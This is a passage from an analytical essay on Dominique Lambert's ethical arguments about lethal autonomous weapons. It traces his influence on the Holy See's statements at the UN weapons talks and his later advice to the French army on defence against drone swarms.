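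Lambert concedes that a well-programmed machine might sometimes behave better than a soldier, but says it could also malfunction or give too much weight to military usefulness. He worries more about what he sees as a loss of confidence in human beings. He argues that moral education can prevent many crimes, and that a well-trained soldier can act as a "fuse" that cuts off the current of violence.

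This does not answer Arkin's main point. Lambert offers no evidence that better training would save as many civilians as better machines. If robots did kill fewer civilians, using soldiers instead would mean more civilian deaths, and Lambert never says how many he would accept. Arkin has much evidence that soldiers commit crimes but very little that robots would do better.

The image of the fuse is more persuasive for crimes that commanders order. A soldier told to shoot prisoners may refuse, but a robot will shoot them even though it feels no hatred, unless its makers have given it the ability to refuse. Arkin himself notes that armies may be reluctant to allow this.

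The two men also disagree less about the ban than their rhetoric suggests. Lambert's ban on innovative weapons would not cover a robot with fixed constraints and a human override, because such a robot is strongly supervised in his terms. Both men hold that a human must always be responsible for what the machine does.

### Müller and Simpson's case for regulation

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Thomas Simpson argued for regulation in *Killer Robots* (2014), a policy memo from Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government. According to the school, Simpson had been an officer in the Royal Marines and Müller had been a conscientious objector in Germany.

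In the French version, *Réguler les robots-tueurs, plutôt que les interdire*, Müller and Simpson (2015) compare failing to develop autonomous weapons to sending infantry into battle without helmets. They would allow such a weapon only if it put both soldiers and civilians at less risk than humans pursuing the same target would. They consider this plausible for some weapons, such as those that target tanks, which have a distinctive heat signature and only military uses. An army would also need a compelling reason to automate the killing, such as the speed of an attack, the number of machines involved or the loss of radio contact.

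Müller and Simpson model responsibility for autonomous weapons on the licensing of medicines. Regulators test a drug and approve it for certain uses. If doctors prescribe it correctly, neither they nor the manufacturer is to blame for known side effects, and the regulator must ensure that the benefits justify the risks. Müller and Simpson want an international agency to set standards for autonomous weapons and national bodies to license them. Selling a weapon that fails the standards would be a war crime, as would using one outside its licence. They think such rules are needed because a state at war gains little by protecting foreign civilians.

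This is a better answer to Lambert's "technological screen" than anything in Arkin's work, because it assigns responsibility in advance. Lambert could object to the comparison with medicine, since patients usually agree to take a drug and hope to benefit from it, while a civilian under attack has not agreed to the risk. A death within the permitted error rate would also count as a side effect, for which neither the commander nor the manufacturer was to blame. Lambert wants someone to answer for each act of killing, so he would see this as the loss of responsibility he fears.

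The licensing model does, however, support Lambert's ban on innovative weapons. A drug keeps the same composition after approval, but a swarm that retrains itself in flight is no longer the product the regulator tested, so a licence would guarantee very little. Müller and Simpson can defend the desert drone much more easily. *Autonomous Killer Robots Are Probably Good News*, Müller's longer version of the argument, includes the radar-guided guns that have protected ships since the 1970s.

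Müller and Simpson thought that states could have the main rules in place by 2020, but this did not happen. Diplomats now often combine the two approaches. Pribetich (2026), in *Rapport sur la proposition de résolution européenne (n° 2748)*, reported to the French National Assembly on a resolution in favour of a binding treaty with both prohibitions and regulations. Lambert's classification could help negotiators draft a treaty that bans innovative weapons and strictly regulates the others, but they would still have to decide what to do about frozen neural networks.

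## What did Lambert advise the Holy See and the French army, and what came of it?

Lambert advised the Holy See to seek a ban on innovative weapons. He later advised the French army that robotic defences are legitimate if they stay within limits that humans set. His advice shows most clearly in an April 2018 speech, in which the Holy See's representative in Geneva used several of his phrases.

### A professor in the delegation

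The United Nations' *List of participants* (2019) for that year's talks on autonomous weapons includes four people in the Holy See's delegation: Archbishop Ivan Jurkovič, who led it, the diplomats Mauro Cionini and Stefano Saldi, and "Mr. Dominique Lambert, Professor". Pauline Warnotte, one of Lambert's co-authors on the 2020 book about robots in armies, was in the Belgian delegation.

Lambert was therefore an official member of the delegation in 2019. But the list does not show whether he was a standing adviser, and governments often bring in an outside expert for a single round of talks.

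Lambert was already working with the mission's staff by 2017. Saldi co-edited the Caritas in Veritate Foundation volume that contains Lambert's report, and wrote its editorial with Father Antoine Abi Ghanem, who also translated the report into English. A participant list from the United Nations (2015) lists Abi Ghanem as an attaché at the Holy See's mission. The foundation published the report under Lambert's name, so it is not a statement by the Holy See. But the foundation's director, Alice de La Rochefoucauld, wrote in the same volume that the mission wanted a treaty banning LAWS "as defined in the first part of this publication", which is Lambert's part. The scope of that treaty is unclear because Lambert gives both the broad American definition of LAWS and his own narrower category of innovative weapons.

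### What the Holy See said before the report

The Holy See opposed autonomous weapons before Lambert published anything on robots. De La Rochefoucauld and Saldi reprint its statements from 2014 to 2016. In May 2014 Archbishop Silvano Tomasi told the first CCW meeting on the subject that decisions over life and death need compassion and insight, which nobody can program. He added that these weapons would leave nobody sufficiently accountable for violations of the law, and would make it too easy for governments to go to war because they would not be risking their own soldiers. He also expected other countries to copy the weapons, as they had copied earlier ones "from crossbows to drones".

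Tomasi's 2014 speech contains little of Lambert's philosophy, but the paper that the mission submitted in April 2015 contains a lot of it. The paper proposes a test of "anthropological coherence", under which a device meant to free people must not end up enslaving them. It cites Levinas on the face of the other person and warns of technological "screens" that hide responsibility. It also gives the example of financial software that ignores rare disasters. All of these points reappear in Lambert's 2017 report. Tomasi's speech to the same meeting, which Vatican Radio (2015) published, mentions robots with "a capacity for innovation".

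The simplest explanation is that Lambert helped write the 2015 paper. But the paper has no named author, and his first article on robots appeared the same year, so the texts alone cannot show who borrowed from whom.

The 2015 paper proposes prohibiting any lethal weapon that could escape effective human control, even if the weapon is not fully autonomous. It argues that such weapons could let people avoid responsibility, would make war less human, and could take decisions away from political leaders by acting faster than they do.

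In April 2016 the mission proposed a more exact standard. Human control of a robot is "significant" only if:

- a person can switch off its autonomous mode at any time;
- people know everything the robot might do;
- people know the area in which it operates, including its boundaries, who and what is inside, and what is likely to happen there.

The last condition has no equivalent in Lambert's classification, which sorts robots by who controls them rather than where they work. It is very hard to meet, since an army can rarely be sure that no shepherd will enter a square of desert. The drone without a radio link would already fail the first condition. The mission's 2016 standard is therefore stricter than Lambert's ban on innovative weapons and leaves less doubt about whether such a drone is allowed.

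The 2017 editorial makes Lambert's ban narrower. Lambert's definition requires only that human supervision be missing from a robot's programming *or* its learning, while Abi Ghanem and Saldi describe a robot without human supervision of its programming, its piloting *and* its learning. They may just have wanted a shorter sentence, but a treaty with their wording would not ban a swarm that retrains itself while an operator watches, one of the weapons that worried Lambert most.

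### The speech of April 2018

On 9 April 2018, Jurkovič addressed the CCW's group of governmental experts. Much of his speech comes from earlier texts. The Catholic news site Crux quoted the speech at length.

| In the speech of April 2018 | Earlier source |
|---|---|
| Autonomous systems "left to manage, rigidly or randomly, fundamental questions" would lead to dehumanisation | Lambert's 2017 report, repeated in the editorial |
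| Any armed intervention must verify its "legitimacy, legality and conformity with its purposes" | Lambert's 2017 report |
| Understanding a situation goes "well beyond the potentialities of algorithms" | Lambert's 2017 report |
| The idea of war by machines conceals "a dangerous lack of confidence in the human person" | The editorial, adapting Lambert |
| Peace needs "a culture of dialogue and cooperation", not an arms race | The editorial |
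| Machines cannot handle moral dilemmas or the principle of double effect | The mission's 2015 paper |
| Moral judgement is more than a "collection of algorithms" | Tomasi's speech of May 2014 |

Under the principle of double effect, an act that does both good and harm can be permissible if the person intends only the good and has a proportionate reason. An objection in the 2015 paper is that the principle depends on intentions, which engineers cannot easily reproduce in a robot.

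Whoever drafted the speech probably took Lambert's best-known sentence from the editorial, where the mission's own staff had already reworked his text. Lambert wrote of fundamental questions "of the lives" of human beings and nations, but the wording in both the editorial and the speech is "related to the lives". The sentence about armed intervention is closer to the report itself, so the drafter seems to have used both.

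The speech shows that Lambert influenced how the Holy See argued, but not that he changed its position, since Tomasi had already rejected autonomous weapons in 2014.

### Later statements, and the place of dignity

In November 2018 Jurkovič asked states to ban these weapons before they became a reality, as Crux (2018) reported. Two months later COMECE (2019), the commission of Catholic bishops' conferences in the European Union, cited the 2017 volume in a paper on robotisation.

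The phrase that lasted longest came from Tomasi, not Lambert. In 2014 he said that the human capacity for moral reasoning and ethical decision-making is more than a collection of algorithms. Jurkovič used a version of this in 2018, and Pope Francis used another in his message for the World Day of Peace in January 2024. According to the American station WZDM, Archbishop Ettore Balestrero, who had taken over the Geneva mission in 2023, told the expert group in August 2024 that no set of algorithms can replicate this capacity, "no matter how complex".

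Balestrero opened that speech with Francis's statement to G7 leaders in June 2024 that no machine should ever choose to take a human life, as the bishops of England and Wales recount in CBCEW's *Holy See* (2024).

Lambert agrees with Francis's rule, but he mainly objects to attackers avoiding responsibility for a killing, while the rule concerns the machine's choice itself. The rule therefore covers weapons with a fixed program or a frozen neural network, which Lambert's ban on innovative weapons does not cover. It is simpler for diplomats to defend, but they still have to say when a machine "chooses" a death and when it only carries out a person's choice.

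### Ten questions for governments

Lambert ended the 2017 volume with a checklist, in an essay called *The Need for an Ethics of the Responsible Person* (2017). He thought that nations with different philosophies could at least discuss the same questions about robots and "augmented" soldiers. In brief, he asks:

1. Do the robots behave predictably and stay in the area that the authorities have set?
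2. Do the people who use robots or undergo augmentation remain free, and do they notice the temptation to prefer an efficient machine to a human being?
3. Can each person still refuse to take part on grounds of conscience?
4. Does the technology serve people and respect their dignity?
5. Can soldiers reverse their augmentations, and do they risk addiction?
6. What happens to the private data that the systems collect?
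7. Will the weapons terrify civilians, or lead the enemy to use terrorism or human shields?
8. Do they leave room for compassion, forgiveness and human contact?
9. Do users understand the limits of algorithms, and how a machine's learning can go wrong?
10. Can people clearly identify who is responsible for what a robot does?

An inspector could check the answers to questions 1 and 10 against test records and written orders. Question 4 is harder to use, because governments that disagree about human dignity will answer it differently. Lambert also sets no pass mark, so a defence ministry could answer all ten questions honestly, find several answers alarming and still buy the weapon.

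The checklist is most useful for weapons Lambert would not ban. He would ban a robot that reprograms itself, which fails question 1. But a remotely piloted drone can pass that question and still terrify a village, and buyers who follow the checklist have to consider that before they use the drone.

### Defence against a swarm

Lambert wrote his 2022 paper as an associate researcher at the research centre of the French army's officer schools at Saint-Cyr Coëtquidan. The paper is not an official position of the army, according to a notice on its first page.

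The paper deals with attacks by so many fast, connected machines that no human could follow them. If several hundred drones approached an air base from every side within a minute, defenders who had given up autonomous weapons might lose the base. But if they replied with a swarm that learns and adapts by itself, they might lose control of it.

Lambert rejects both surrendering to the threat and copying an enemy's barbarity. He thinks a government would commit a serious moral failure if it didn't do everything it could to protect its citizens, but that a country that wins by giving up its respect for people has lost something essential. He also doubts that better machines win wars, and quotes the French general Vincent Desportes, who argues that technological superiority helps with techniques and tactics, while wars are won at the operational, strategic and political levels. Lambert would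 therefore try diplomacy first, and he makes three proposals.

Lambert wants international procedures for reviewing highly autonomous weapons while they are still in development. He starts from Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which leaves each state to review its own new weapons and does not require it to publish the result. The United States has not ratified the protocol, though it reviews weapons under its own rules. An international procedure could address some of these weaknesses, but Lambert does not say who would carry out the reviews or what would happen if a state refused to cooperate.

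The Martens clause matters because reviewers who checked only whether a treaty forbids a weapon would approve almost anything new. The clause adds humanity and the public conscience as tests, but it gives reviewers no method for deciding hard cases. In 1996 the International Court of Justice called the clause an effective means of dealing with rapid changes in military technology. But the court could not decide whether a state may use nuclear weapons when its survival is at stake, and a government facing a swarm might well claim that its survival is at stake.

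Lambert also wants countries to use AI to detect threats early and to share what they learn. He fears that a small group of countries with the best intelligence would create new tensions, so he wants the system to be as open as possible. His model is the organisation set up under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which uses stations around the world to detect explosions and radioactive particles in the air.

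The comparison has an obvious weakness, because installing new software doesn't shake the ground as a nuclear test does. A remotely piloted drone and an autonomous one can look identical from outside, and an update could turn one into the other overnight. A monitoring system might detect large stocks of drones or the start of an attack, but it could rarely determine how autonomous the machines were. Lambert admits that the question is not simple and asks only for a detailed study.

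Lambert would allow purely defensive robotic systems that protect people and installations. These systems may do things their operator did not specifically order, but only within limits set by military and political intentions, a rule he calls the permanent preservation of the meaning of actions. Someone must also be able to trace who is responsible.

This is hard to reconcile with the paper's own warning about collective behaviour. If engineers keep each drone within a boundary, the swarm stays within it too. But if two swarms react to each other, drones that each obey their limits may still use up all their ammunition in seconds, or turn a minor incident into a battle that nobody ordered. The defenders would therefore also need limits on the whole system, such as a maximum rate of fire.

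### Did Lambert soften his position?

Lambert's position had changed in one respect by 2022, when he accepted part of the argument for armed robots as a defence. In 2017 he had discussed swarms that overwhelm a country's defences, but mainly as a source of temptation. He warned that states might stockpile armed robots to deter such attacks, start an arms race and create instability, as they had with nuclear weapons. He also predicted that states would find it much harder to agree on a ban once someone presented these weapons as a defence.

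He also relaxed his definition of human control. In 2017 he held that significant supervision required a person who could step in. In 2022 he accepted either a direct link between the authorities and the machine or one that rests on a "well-studied" division of work between human and machine. This could allow a defence system that nobody can correct during the few seconds of an attack.

His position on innovative weapons hardly changed. He still calls it illegitimate to use weapons that might escape the control of those who deploy them, and wants legal means to stop their development. He also warns against systems that relearn without supervision during combat. He does not repeat word for word his earlier demand for a ban in all cases, perhaps because he was writing for soldiers who had asked how to defend themselves.

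The concession barely weakens his position if the defences shoot only at unmanned drones, since nobody has to die. But "protecting installations" could also describe an automatic gun that fires at people who approach a fence. Lambert does not rule out such a gun, although it would contradict his view that people cannot delegate vital decisions about human beings to objects.

No known document shows that the French army adopted his proposals. France's defence ethics committee had already made a similar distinction in April 2021, when it advised against fully autonomous lethal weapons but accepted some with limited autonomy. That distinction in French policy therefore did not come from Lambert's paper.

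### The Geneva talks in 2026

Tomasi had hoped in 2014 that states would act early, as they did in 1995 when they banned blinding lasers before any army had used them in war. By August 2024 it was too late for that, and Balestrero complained that armies were testing new and more sophisticated weapons on battlefields (National Catholic Register, *Vatican Again Calls for a Moratorium on Killer Robots*). He asked for a legally binding instrument and, until states agree on one, an immediate moratorium on developing and using LAWS (quoted in Catholic News World, *Vatican's UN Observer, Archbishop Balestrero, Calls for a Ban on Lethal A.I*, 2024).

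On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons. Experts have two years to draft them. *The Science Diplomat* reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (November 2026) that governments left open whether the rules will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. Because the CCW decides by consensus, either country could block a treaty there.

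The Holy See may still get its binding instrument, but unlike a moratorium, an agreement to draft rules does not oblige any state to stop building or using these weapons in the meantime. No known document connects the agreement with Lambert's advice. The Holy See is one of more than 120 parties to the CCW, and the Red Cross, campaign groups and many other governments had also spent years pressing for rules.
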